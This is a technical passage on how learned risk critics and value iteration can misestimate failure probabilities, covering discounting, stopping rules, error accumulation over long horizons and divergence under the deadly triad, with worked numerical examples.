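A fixed horizon is often a better repair. If the state includes the number of steps left, no state can recur, so the equation has only one solution, even without a discount. The calculation for stratospheric warmings described earlier worked this way, since the season ended in February. Such an estimate leaves out failures beyond the horizon, but it is still the probability of a definite event, failure within the horizon.

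### Discounted margins

Margin critics have the same problem with loops. Let ℓ(s) be the present distance to failure, negative once the agent is inside the failure region. The smallest margin that the agent will have if it acts as safely as possible satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum is over the available actions. In a loop where the clearance is always 2 metres, any V up to 2 solves this. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version:

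V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }.

In the loop, only V = 2 solves the new equation. When γ is close to 1, the equation's solution approximates the smallest future margin under the safest available behaviour, so a negative value is meant to indicate that failure is unavoidable. Some guardrails for language-model agents, described in a later section, use this equation.

The discount mixes the present margin into the answer, which can hide a distant failure. Suppose a vehicle will keep a clearance of 10 metres for 200 steps and will then, whatever it does, end up 1 metre inside the forbidden region. The correct V is −1. At γ = 0.99, the equation gives 10 − 11 × 0.134, or about 8.5 metres, and the result is positive whenever the failure is ten or more steps away. At γ = 0.9999, the result is negative for failures up to about 950 steps away.

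Several groups have looked for discounted equations that distort the solution less. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, give one whose numerical approximation is the only fixed point of a contraction. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends discounting to tasks where the agent must also reach a target. For such tasks, Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a contracting equation whose solution is positive exactly where the agent can succeed.

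One way to preserve the sign is to multiply each future margin by the discount instead of averaging it with the present one. The vehicle's −1 then becomes −0.134, which is still negative. After 1,000 steps it would be −0.00004, and a small error in a neural network could easily flip its sign. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of error for a related discounted critic. If one can certify that the critic is off by at most ε, the method gives an inner and an outer boundary for the set of unsafe states, and the states between the two remain undecided. None of this helps with probabilities, because their size matters and not just their sign.

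### Stopping too early

Suppose there is no discount and no endless loop, so the equation has exactly one solution. An agent waits for a rare event. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.999999, and otherwise it fails or ends safely with equal probability. It is certain to leave that state eventually, so u = 0.5.

Value iteration from zero gives 0.0000005 after the first round. Programs usually stop once an update changes no estimate by more than some tolerance, often 0.000001. The first change is already smaller than that, so the program stops and returns a millionth of the true probability. The tolerance limits only the last change, and here the remaining error is always about a million times the next change. Getting within 1% of the truth takes 4.6 million rounds. Measuring the change relative to the current estimate helps only partly. With the same tolerance, the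 program would stop after about 690,000 rounds, at 0.25.

Probabilistic model checkers, which compute failure probabilities from a complete mathematical model of a system, worked like this for years. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular ones had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago. Haddad and Monmege then showed how inaccurate the results could be. The table lists some measured cases, including results from two of these tools, MRMC and PRISM.

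| Model | Correct value | Value iteration result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 states, tool MRMC (Baier and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 41 states, PRISM (Baier and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.1943 |
| Error handler (Baier and colleagues) | 0.6871 | 0.3286 |

In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) add a small model with a true probability of 0.75. PRISM and Storm, another widely used tool, both returned 0.7248 for it at a tolerance of one in a million. All these results are too low, as they must be when the iteration starts from zero.

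Most models produce smaller errors. Baier and colleagues checked 294 standard benchmark problems, which included expected costs as well as probabilities. In 67 of them the result was off by more than the tolerance of one in a million, but only two errors exceeded 0.001 and none exceeded 0.01. The error handler was not among these benchmarks but came from separate work on a realistic model, so large errors aren't confined to examples built to produce them.

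### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs the calculation twice, from 0 and from 1. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can safely stop when they are close enough. For the waiting agent, the upper sequence also starts very slowly, moving from 1 to 0.9999995, but the wide gap between the sequences shows that the calculation is far from finished. The method is reliable but can be slow. It takes about 13 million rounds here and took about 300,000 on Quatmann and Katoen's small model. It also requires a unique solution. In a closed loop, the upper sequence would stay at 1 forever, so one has to remove such loops beforehand.

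Quatmann and Katoen found a way to get useful bounds much sooner. For each state s, their method computes x(s), the chance of failing within k steps, and y(s), the chance of still being undecided after k steps. Let M be the highest failure probability of any undecided state. An agent starting in the state with this probability can fail within k steps, or it can still be undecided after k steps and then fail with probability at most M. So M ≤ x + y · M, which gives M ≤ x/(1 − y). The largest value of x/(1 − y) over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability of each of them, and by the same argument the smallest is a lower bound.

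For the waiting agent, one step gives x = 0.0000005 and y = 0.999999, so x/(1 − y) = 0.5 and the answer is exact. In one of the paper's examples, the three undecided states have ratios of 0.00003/0.00004, 0.003/0.004 and 0.3/0.4 after three steps, which all equal the exact answer, 0.75. But on 130 benchmark problems, the method was on average only about 20% faster than interval iteration.

Hartmanns and Kaminski run ordinary value iteration until it stops, guess an upper bound slightly above the result, and test it. If applying the equation once more raises none of the guessed values, they are valid upper bounds, because the true probability is the smallest solution. In their five-state example, where the true probability is 0.5, iteration with a loose tolerance stops at 0.42. The guess of 0.47 rises to 0.476 at the next update, so it fails the test. After more iterations with a tighter tolerance,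 the lower value is 0.474, and the new guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519. The true probability must therefore lie between 0.474 and 0.524.

These methods are now standard. In the comparison in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Storm's default value iteration came with error guarantees. *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) tests the main algorithms in two model checkers and recommends value iteration, including the optimistic variant, as a sensible default. However, *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) shows that even interval iteration can return incorrect results if the computer rounds each number to the nearest one it can store. The remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

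*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the interval, sound and optimistic methods all assume a finite model with known probabilities. A risk critic instead learns from sampled transitions, using a neural network that fits them imperfectly. One could still train two critics, one with initial estimates near 0 and the other near 1. If they disagree, either training is unfinished or the data are insufficient to determine the answer. Agreement is mildly reassuring but guarantees nothing, since both critics may have the same gaps in their data.

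### Slow convergence when learning from data

Online TD also learns very slowly about the waiting agent. While the agent stays where it is, each update compares the estimate with itself, so the estimate doesn't change. It changes only when the agent exits, which happens once in a million steps. With a step size of 0.1, the average estimate needs about seven exits, or seven million steps, to get halfway from zero to the true value.

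This mistake can't be seen from the training loss. The critic's average squared error against the TD targets is 0.0000005 if it outputs 0 for this state and 0.00000025 if it outputs the correct 0.5, so both look like excellent fits.

Least-squares TD, the method that Cheng and Weare analysed, avoids slow iteration by solving the estimated equations directly, but it requires a table or a fixed set of features. In *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation*, Strahan, Guo and colleagues (2023) sought a similar method for neural networks. They start from a common form of TD training that freezes the current network, computes targets from it, fits a new network to those targets and repeats. Each repetition is roughly one round of value iteration. The number of rounds needed is proportional to the average time until the process exits, divided by the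 number of steps each target spans. For the waiting agent, that is on the order of a million rounds with one-step targets, or a thousand with targets that span a thousand steps.

They tested this on a simulated particle moving randomly over a landscape with several basins. The network had to estimate the probability that the particle reaches one particular basin before another. When an intermediate basin was shallow, they expected a few dozen rounds to be enough, and the estimates were accurate. They then deepened that basin so that the particle stayed there for about a hundred times the span of a target. The estimates were still wrong after hundreds of rounds, mostly in and around that basin.

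Their faster scheme works because the slow part of the error shrinks from round to round but keeps nearly the same shape. Here, that part is concentrated in the intermediate basin. They train another function to approximate the shape, then solve a small set of linear equations to find how much of it to add to the estimate. Four rounds with both functions, followed by ten ordinary rounds, gave an accurate result where hundreds of ordinary rounds had failed. For the waiting agent, where the error has only one possible shape, the same idea amounts to dividing by 1 − y, as in sound value iteration.

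Strahan and colleagues also found that, in the shallow version, replacing the squared error with a logistic loss improved accuracy for probabilities near 0 and 1 without making the others worse. Squared error barely penalizes an estimate of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.0001, even though the estimate is ten times too high.

Each extra function removes one slow pattern, and a process that can get stuck in many places has many slow patterns. When Strahan and colleagues estimated the five slowest patterns of a small molecule, the decay rates of the first four were very accurate. The results for the fifth were too low and varied considerably between training runs, possibly because the fourth and fifth patterns decay at almost the same rate. A language-model agent might have far more than five slow patterns, for example one for each kind of subtask on which it can stall.

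## How small errors add up over a long horizon

No trained critic satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Even if the equation has only one solution and training runs long enough, the estimate for a state will differ slightly from the average of the estimates for its successors. Bootstrapping carries each of these mismatches back to all earlier states, so they add up.

Researchers call the mismatch at a state s its Bellman error:

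e(s) = û(s) − Σ P(s′ | s) · û(s′).

An overseer cares about the value error, d(s) = û(s) − u(s), which is the difference between the estimate and the true failure probability. The true u has no Bellman error, so subtracting its equation gives

d(s) = e(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) · d(s′).

The value error at s is the Bellman error at s plus the expected value error at the next state. That value error breaks down in the same way, and so on until the episode ends, where the value is known and the error is zero. So the value error at s is the expected sum of the Bellman errors along the rest of the episode. If no Bellman error is larger than e, the value error is at most e times the expected number of remaining steps. With a discount factor γ, a Bellman error k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the value error, now measured against the discounted value, is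 at most e/(1 − γ).

Suppose an agent's episodes last 1,000 steps and each episode fails with probability 0.0001. If the critic's estimate at every step is 0.00001 higher than the average of the next estimates, the estimate at the start is too high by 0.01, which is a hundred times the true risk. If it is 0.00001 lower instead, ten steps of error are enough to offset a risk of 0.0001. Errors with random signs produce a much smaller total error because they partly cancel. A thousand independent errors of plus or minus 0.00001 typically add up to about 0.0003, which is still three times the true risk.

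The bound depends on the average length of an episode, not on the number of steps needed to reach a failure. The database agent needs three steps to destroy any records, but 99 in 100 of its episodes end after the first step, so episodes starting from Routine last 1.011 steps on average. Bellman errors of 0.00001 in all three states would change the estimate for Routine by about 0.00001, or 5% of its true risk. For the agent that waits a million steps for a rare event, an estimate of 0 has a Bellman error of only 0.0000005, but multiplying that by a million steps gives 0.5, which is exactly the value error.

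Relative errors compound at each step. If every estimate is 0.1% higher than the average of the estimates at the next step, the estimated risk of a failure 1,000 steps away is 2.7 times too high. With a 1% error, it is about 21,000 times too high, as long as the resulting estimate stays below 1. A discount factor of 0.99 causes an error in the other direction, lowering the estimate by 1% at every step.

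### Why counting does less harm than the worst case

If every kind of error grew like this, least-squares TD could not have worked on the chain with two ridges. At n = 80, a process that starts in the middle of that chain takes more than 20 million steps on average to reach an end. Cheng and Weare set out the standard argument for why the method ought to fail. In matrix form, the Bellman equation is

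(I − S) u = b,

where S contains the probabilities of moving between states that are not ends, b contains the probabilities of moving directly into failure, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of S come from counting and are slightly wrong. According to the classical theory of linear equations, a relative error in the matrix can grow in the solution by a factor of up to the condition number,

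κ = ‖(I − S)⁻¹‖ · ‖I − S‖,

where the double bars measure the size of a matrix.

Their Lemma 1 states that ‖(I − S)⁻¹‖ is at least E[T]/τ. Here τ is the number of steps each training example spans, S contains the τ-step transition probabilities, and E[T] is the expected time until the episode ends, starting from the distribution that the process settles into while it has not yet ended. For τ = 1, this is because each entry of (I − S)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to one state from another, so each row adds up to the expected number of steps until the episode ends from that state. On the chain, ‖I − S‖ does not shrink as n grows, so the condition number is very large. This seems to leave a choice between very many short examples and examples about as long as whole episodes, and neither would be much better than Monte Carlo.

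Cheng and Weare used 5.1 million transitions at n = 80, and with that much data the counted probabilities are typically off by a little under 0.002. Multiplying that error by 20 million gives a bound too large to be useful, but the typical error next to the safe end was about 6%.

The worst case requires errors that counting can't produce. For example, adding to the true process a one-in-ten-million chance per step of jumping from the middle straight to failure would raise the failure probability in the middle from 0.5 to more than 0.8, because the process spends so long there. But the true process has no such jump, so the jump never appears in the data and its estimated probability is exactly zero.

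Counting gets the probabilities of real moves wrong, but the estimated probabilities for each state still add up to 1. A miscount therefore only shifts weight from one neighbour to another, which matters only if the neighbours have different failure probabilities. The failure probability is close to 0.5 throughout the middle of the chain, so miscounts there change almost nothing, even though the process passes through these states millions of times. Cheng and Weare's variance formula shows the same thing. Each state contributes the squared expected number of visits to it, multiplied by the average squared change in u over one training example from that state, and divided by the state's share of the data. The change in u is tiny in the states with the most visits.

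A neural network has neither protection. It can have a Bellman error in a region where u is flat, and because similar states share parameters, the error may well have the same sign throughout the region. A Bellman error of 0.00000001 with the same sign across the middle of the chain would shift the estimates there by more than 0.2. An error that small is less than the gap between neighboring values near 0.5 in the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) lists unfinished iteration, approximation error and data from another policy as sources of error that can spread through bootstrapping into the final values. Errors from these sources need not average out as counting errors do.

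### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Developers can measure a critic's Bellman error, at least on recorded transitions, but they can't measure its value error without knowing the true risk. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that the Bellman error is an unreliable guide to the value error. The Bellman error is the difference between the value error now and the average value error one step later, so if the critic's estimates at both steps are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels.

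Suppose only the last step of the 1,000-step agent's run is random, so the true risk is 0.0001 before every step. Critic A's estimate is too high by 0.00001 times the number of steps remaining. Critic B's estimate is off by 0.0001 in every state, randomly too high or too low.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value error at the start | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average size of the Bellman error | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
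| Average squared Bellman error | 0.0000000001 | 0.00000002 |

Critic A's squared Bellman error is 200 times smaller than Critic B's, but its estimate at the start is a hundred times further from the truth. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Bellman error can constrain value error only loosely. With γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

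Missing data make a low Bellman error even less reliable as a sign of accuracy. If the logs show the database agent moving from Elevated to Exposed but don't record what happened afterwards, a critic can assign any catastrophe probability to Exposed and a tenth of that to Elevated, and its Bellman error on these data will be zero.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, where they could estimate the true values by running the policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. Another fitted the network to targets from a frozen copy, the common procedure described earlier. With a million transitions from the policy itself, direct minimisation gave the lowest Bellman errors but typically the highest value errors. A Monte Carlo method had the highest Bellman errors.

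The gap widened when the data came from noisier versions of the policy. For the humanoid robot at the highest noise level, direct minimisation reached an average squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. The frozen-target method had an average squared Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10%. It was more accurate than direct minimisation on all 25 noisy data sets.

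When Fujimoto and colleagues looked at one training method at a time, using data from the policy itself, the Bellman error and the value error were strongly correlated. A falling Bellman error may therefore show that a particular training run is making progress. It can't show which of two differently trained critics is more accurate, or whether either one's risk estimates are close to the truth. The frozen-target method's loss is no better as a measure of accuracy.

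### Experiments with longer horizons

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated combination lock to look for this accumulation. The lock has two buttons and a row of 256 to 4,096 positions. The correct button moves the agent one position forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the end, so under perfect play the correct value of a position is minus the number of steps left.

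One network learned from one-step targets and another from targets that span 64 steps. As the lock got longer, the one-step network's success rate fell faster. Both networks fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network had much larger value errors, and these grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-changing targets brought little or no improvement.

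The lock has no randomness and the data covered every position and both buttons, so neither bad luck nor missing states can explain the result. However, the targets use the higher of the two buttons' estimates, which can introduce selection bias, so the lock is not a pure test of estimating a fixed policy's value.

Park and colleagues also trained simulated robots on fixed data sets of up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual size. The tasks included moving eight cubes into place and solving puzzles in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. The table compares success rates after training on a billion transitions. The multi-step critic used targets of 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the cubes. SHARSA, their hierarchical method, picks a subgoal the same number of steps ahead, using a critic that bootstraps from subgoal to subgoal. A separate policy that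 imitates the data handles the steps in between.

| Task | One-step critic | Multi-step critic | SHARSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 21% |

More data did not help the one-step critic on the smaller puzzle, where it had already reached 17% with a million transitions. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not come close to solving all of them. On tasks with fewer cubes or buttons, the one-step method generally improved as the data grew.

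Success rates are indirect evidence about critics, because they also depend on how well the policy uses the critic's estimates. SHARSA changes both the critic and the policy. The comparison between one-step and multi-step targets is cleaner, because the two methods used the same network size and kind of loss.

### What fewer bootstraps cost

A target that spans n steps divides the number of bootstraps by n. In the 1,000-step example, 50-step targets leave 20 bootstraps. If each target is off by the same 0.00001, the error at the start falls from 0.01 to 0.0002, which is still twice the true risk.

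The price is partly variance. A longer target includes more of what happened by chance in one episode. In Park and colleagues' tests, the multi-step critic scored 0% on the smaller puzzle with a million transitions, against 17% for the one-step critic. (They had tuned the settings on the largest data sets, which may have made the small-data result worse.)

Multi-step targets can also introduce bias when the data come from someone other than the agent, because the steps inside the target reflect the behaviour of whoever took them. If careful human operators produced the logs, a 50-step target combines the operators' risk over those 50 steps with the critic's estimate of the agent's risk afterwards, which is too low overall for a less careful agent. One-step targets limit this problem, because the critic can take the recorded action as given and use the agent's own policy from the next step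 on. Park and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their methods, which implicitly assume that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

Shortening the horizon also limits the accumulation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, errors of 0.00001 per step can add up to at most 0.001, however long the episode, but discounting also removes most of the risk of distant failures from the estimate. A fixed horizon of 100 steps gives the same limit without distorting the risk within those steps.

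A hierarchical critic keeps the whole horizon and bootstraps only at certain points. The driving critic described earlier, which estimates the risk of whole manoeuvres, could serve as the lower level of such a system. For a software agent, the natural places to bootstrap might be the ends of subtasks. If 1,000 steps form 20 subtasks, the upper critic bootstraps 20 times. Someone still has to decide where each subtask ends, and the risk within each subtask still has to be estimated. An extra level doesn't always help. When Park and colleagues had a simulated humanoid walk through a large maze, using 100 million transitions, the multi-step critic reached 91% and SHARSA 53%. They note that two levels reduce the accumulation of errors but don't remove it.

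### Critics for long chains of reasoning

When a language model reasons at length, its critic has a very long horizon, because each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, trains a critic alongside the language model and uses it to estimate which tokens improved the expected result. On mathematics problems, where a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the critic estimates the probability that an unfinished solution will end in a correct answer. This is like estimating a failure probability, except that the outcome being predicted is success.

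In an early check, *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO's critics often misjudged unfinished solutions and were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. It replaced the critic with a Monte Carlo estimate like ProbGuard's, the share of correct answers among several new completions from each intermediate point. This estimate is unbiased, and sampling more completions reduces its variance but takes more computing time. Each round of training was generally slower, but the method reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

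However, these errors are not clear evidence that errors build up over a long horizon. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe PPO's critic as learning from the results of finished solutions, not from its own later estimates. Its errors therefore show that predicting the outcome of a half-finished text is hard even without bootstrapping.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied critics that bootstrap. When they used standard PPO settings to train a model to write long solutions, its solutions became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced part of the problem to how the critic is initialised. Developers usually start it from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give lower scores to less complete ones. The critic's estimates therefore rise along the response even when nothing has improved. PPO credits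 each rise to the last token, and these small errors add up in the same direction. Early tokens get the most undeserved credit, which pushes the model towards shorter answers.

The critic's targets were another part of the problem. PPO usually mixes targets of all lengths, with weights that depend on a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the target spans one step, at λ = 1 it is the final outcome, and at the common setting of 0.95 the average span is about 20 tokens. The outcome has a weight of λ^k in the target for a token k places before the end. With λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.6% at 100 places and practically zero at 1,000. Unlike a discount, λ does not change the equation's correct solution, but information about the outcome can reach early tokens only through the critic's own estimates, over many rounds of training.

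Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on the outcomes of responses from a fixed model until its estimates settled. They kept λ = 1 for the critic throughout and used lower values only to update the language model, where lower variance speeds up learning. On problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, the score rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and leaving out either change made the results worse. The scores measure the language model's answers, so they show the critic's improvement only indirectly.

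Setting λ = 1 removes bootstrapping from the critic's training. This is practical in mathematics because correct and incorrect answers are both common enough for finished solutions to be informative. For a rare failure, the critic would again need about 100/u episodes.

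## How training on another policy's data can make estimates diverge

The errors described so far are small mismatches that add up along an episode. Training can also make an error grow without limit over successive updates, even if the data are accurate and the critic could represent the right answer exactly. This can happen when a critic combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad" in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Each part is useful by itself, and most risk critics need all three.

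### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a small example from the 1990s. An agent in state A moves to state B and then stays there forever. Failure is impossible, so the true failure probability is 0 in both states. The critic has a single adjustable weight w, and its estimates are û(A) = w and û(B) = 2w. Both estimates are correct when w = 0.

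With function approximation, a TD update changes the weight instead of an entry in a table:

w ← w + α · (γ · û(s′) − û(s)) · φ(s),

where φ(s) is the amount by which û(s) changes per unit of w, which is 1 at A and 2 at B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a step size of α = 0.1, the step from A to B gives

w + 0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 1.098w.

The estimate for A is below its target, so the update raises w. But this raises the estimate for B twice as much, which moves the target further away. If training repeats only this step, w grows by 9.8% each time. An estimated risk of 0.1% at A reaches about 11% after 50 updates and passes 100% after 74.

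The step from B to itself instead reduces w by 0.4%, to w + 0.1 × (1.98w − 2w) × 2 = 0.996w. An agent passes through A once and then stays in B, so almost all the data from its own long-run behaviour come from this step. After one update at A and a thousand at B, a stated risk of 0.1% has fallen to about 0.002%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

It takes about 23 updates at B to undo one at A, so w grows whenever A supplies more than about 4% of the data. Kang (2026) works through the same case in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, with 99% of the data from A, and also finds exponential growth.

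In this example, data count as off-policy if states appear in them with different frequencies than in the agent's own long-run behaviour. The agent has no choices to make, so the data contain no actions chosen by another policy.

Taking away any one part of the triad stops the growth. A Monte Carlo target would be 0, because no episode fails, and each update at A would reduce w by 10%. If the estimates were stored in a table, updates at A would not change the estimate for B, so the estimate for A would approach 0.99 times B's starting value, which might be wrong but would not grow. When van Hasselt and colleagues made the critic more flexible by adding a second adjustable parameter, the estimates first grew rapidly as before, then converged to zero.

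### Why the sampling frequencies matter

TD with function approximation in effect alternates between applying the Bellman equation to the current estimates and replacing the result with the closest function the critic can represent, a step called projection. With a discount, the first step is a contraction, but projection can undo the contraction.

In the example, the Bellman equation turns the estimates (w, 2w) into (1.98w, 1.98w). The critic can only represent pairs in which the second number is twice the first, so the best-fitting weight depends on how much each state counts. The new weight is 0.99w if only B counts, 1.98w if only A counts, and about 1.19w if both count equally.

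*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that TD converges for linear critics, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, when each state is weighted by the long-run fraction of time the process spends there. Under these weights, the projection never increases the distance between two functions and the Bellman step reduces it, so the combination is a contraction. Under any other weights, the projection may increase distances by more than the Bellman step reduces them.

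*Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy on the same results, adds a converse. For any sampling frequencies that differ from a given long-run distribution, TD diverges for some process with that distribution and some linear critic. Some mismatches are still harmless. In the two-state example, A can supply up to 4% of the data without making TD diverge, although its long-run share is zero.

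The best-known counterexample comes from *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as five outer states that all lead to one inner state, with all six appearing equally often in the data. The weights of a linear critic then grow without bound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear critic that diverges on the process's own data, so the survey's claim that any two parts of the triad are safe together is too strong for nonlinear critics. They called their example somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could diverge in the same way.

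### What limiting the output to between 0 and 1 can cure

A risk critic's output should be a probability, so it seems natural to force it to stay between 0 and 1. The effects below are derived from the two-state example, not from experiments.

Suppose the critic caps its estimates at 1, and training again uses only the step from A to B. The estimates grow as before until the one for B reaches 1, after about 67 updates. From then on the target for A stays at 0.99, and the estimate for A settles there. The cap keeps the estimates finite, but the critic now gives a risk of 99% at A and 100% at B, when the true risk is 0 at both.

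Divergence can also make the estimated risk too low. Suppose B carries a real risk, and the critic's estimates equal the true values plus w at A and 2w at B. Then w is the error, and it follows the same updates as before. If w starts slightly below zero, the estimates fall to their lower limit of zero, even though both states carry some risk.

The limit also removes a warning sign. An estimated probability of 300% proves that something has gone wrong, but a critic with the limit never outputs one. Developers can keep the warning by recording the critic's estimate before applying the limit.

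Limiting the estimates can still be part of a sound method. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a linear learner that truncates its estimates and uses a target network, the slowly changing copy mentioned earlier. This learner is provably stable, up to an error that depends on how well the critic can represent the true values.

### How often estimates became impossible in Atari games

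The early counterexamples were small and artificial, but a program called the deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play many Atari video games with all three parts of the triad. DQN uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will always choose the action with the highest estimate afterwards. Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to know why DQN worked, so they trained variants of it on 57 games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so all true values had to be between −100 and 100. They counted the runs in which an estimate fell outside that range.

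Plain Q-learning produced impossible values in 61% of its runs, though no run diverged to infinity. Estimates often grew past a million and then usually fell back below 100, much like the estimates in the two-state example with a second parameter.

| Change in settings | Learning method | Runs with impossible values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets of 10 steps instead of 1 | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
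| Larger network | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |
| Strongly prioritised sampling instead of uniform | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
| Strongly prioritised sampling instead of uniform | Double Q-learning | 2% → 23% |

Prioritised sampling replays the transitions with the largest TD errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the next action and a slower copy to evaluate it. Longer targets reduced divergence the most. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, so the result for network size surprised them, though the larger networks did play better.

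Some of this instability comes from choosing the highest estimate, which causes a bias that the next section covers. A variant that corrected for this bias but used no slow copy for the estimates produced impossible values in 33% of runs, about half the rate of plain Q-learning. A critic that estimates the risk of a fixed policy doesn't choose the highest estimate, so it might be more stable than these figures suggest.

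However, the limit of 100 catches only extreme errors, since realistic values in these games were usually much smaller. The equivalent limit for a risk critic is 1, so an estimate of 1% would fall within it even if the true risk were one in a million, ten thousand times lower. Agents with impossible values generally played worse, but a few with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly. A roughly correct ranking would not be enough for an overseer who compares the risk estimate with a fixed tolerance.

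### Instability measured in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are more stable with ordinary settings, but developers can still make them diverge. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran 612 training runs on five simulated robots. They used very wide critics without normalisation and made between 2 and 16 training updates for every step the robot took. A program stopped any run whose critic loss exceeded 100 million or whose average estimate exceeded a million in magnitude.

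At four updates per step, the program stopped 31 of 64 runs on a two-legged walker within 80,000 steps, and 11 of 32 on a four-legged robot. It stopped none of 40 runs on the other three robots. The runs on each robot differed only in their random seed. Estimates were still growing in 30 of the 33 walker runs that finished, so a finished run had not necessarily converged.

Bu and colleagues designed this as a stress test. With a standard-size critic trained on smaller batches, the estimates on the walker stayed bounded even at 16 updates per step, though the researchers followed them for only 40,000 steps. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network, reduced the number of stopped walker runs from 17 of 32 to none, but it also lowered the median score.

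Bu and colleagues used the growth of the estimates between steps 5,000 and 15,000 to predict which runs would be stopped sooner. This put 78% of comparable pairs of runs in the right order on the walker and 98% on the four-legged robot. In the runs that were later stopped, the estimates grew after step 15,000 by a further typical factor of 122 on the walker and 389 on the four-legged robot. An alarm based on growth would therefore have come much earlier than one that waits for an absurd value.

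These robots kept collecting new data with their current policies, which can correct some mistakes. Offline learning can't correct mistakes this way because it uses only a fixed set of recordings. *AdamO* (2026), which proposes a new optimiser for offline learning, still describes the field as highly susceptible to unbounded divergence.

*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared several offline methods on recordings in which the average discounted outcome was −1.36. A basic method that repeatedly fits a network to its own targets gave values that were much too high and varied widely with the training settings. Conservative Q-learning, which pushes values down, came much closer to the recorded average. The comparison is rough because a learned policy may do better than the recorded one. The equivalent precaution in a risk critic would push the estimated risk up.

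### Remedies and their guarantees

DQN's remedy was the target network, a copy of the network that is held fixed while it supplies the training targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to this copy and to the replay of stored experience, which made training stable enough in practice without removing the underlying instability. In the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence. With data from A alone, each complete fit to the frozen targets multiplies w by 1.98, and the larger w is then copied to the target network. Kang proves that training with complete fits is the same as repeating the Bellman step and the projection, so it fails to converge under the same conditions.

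Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that linear critics converge on off-policy data if training adds a penalty on large weights and limits how far the copy can move. The penalty can make a risk critic underestimate risk, though. With a penalty of strength η, fitting the estimate for A to a target y gives y/(1 + η). In the two-state example, each round then multiplies w by 1.98/(1 + η), which is below 1 only if η is greater than 0.98. Just above that strength, training is stable, but a correct target of 20% becomes an estimate of about 10%.

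Even without a penalty, estimates can converge and still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that the TD solution can be arbitrarily far from the true values if the data are off-policy and the critic can't represent those values exactly. One advantage of their penalty is that it bounds this error.

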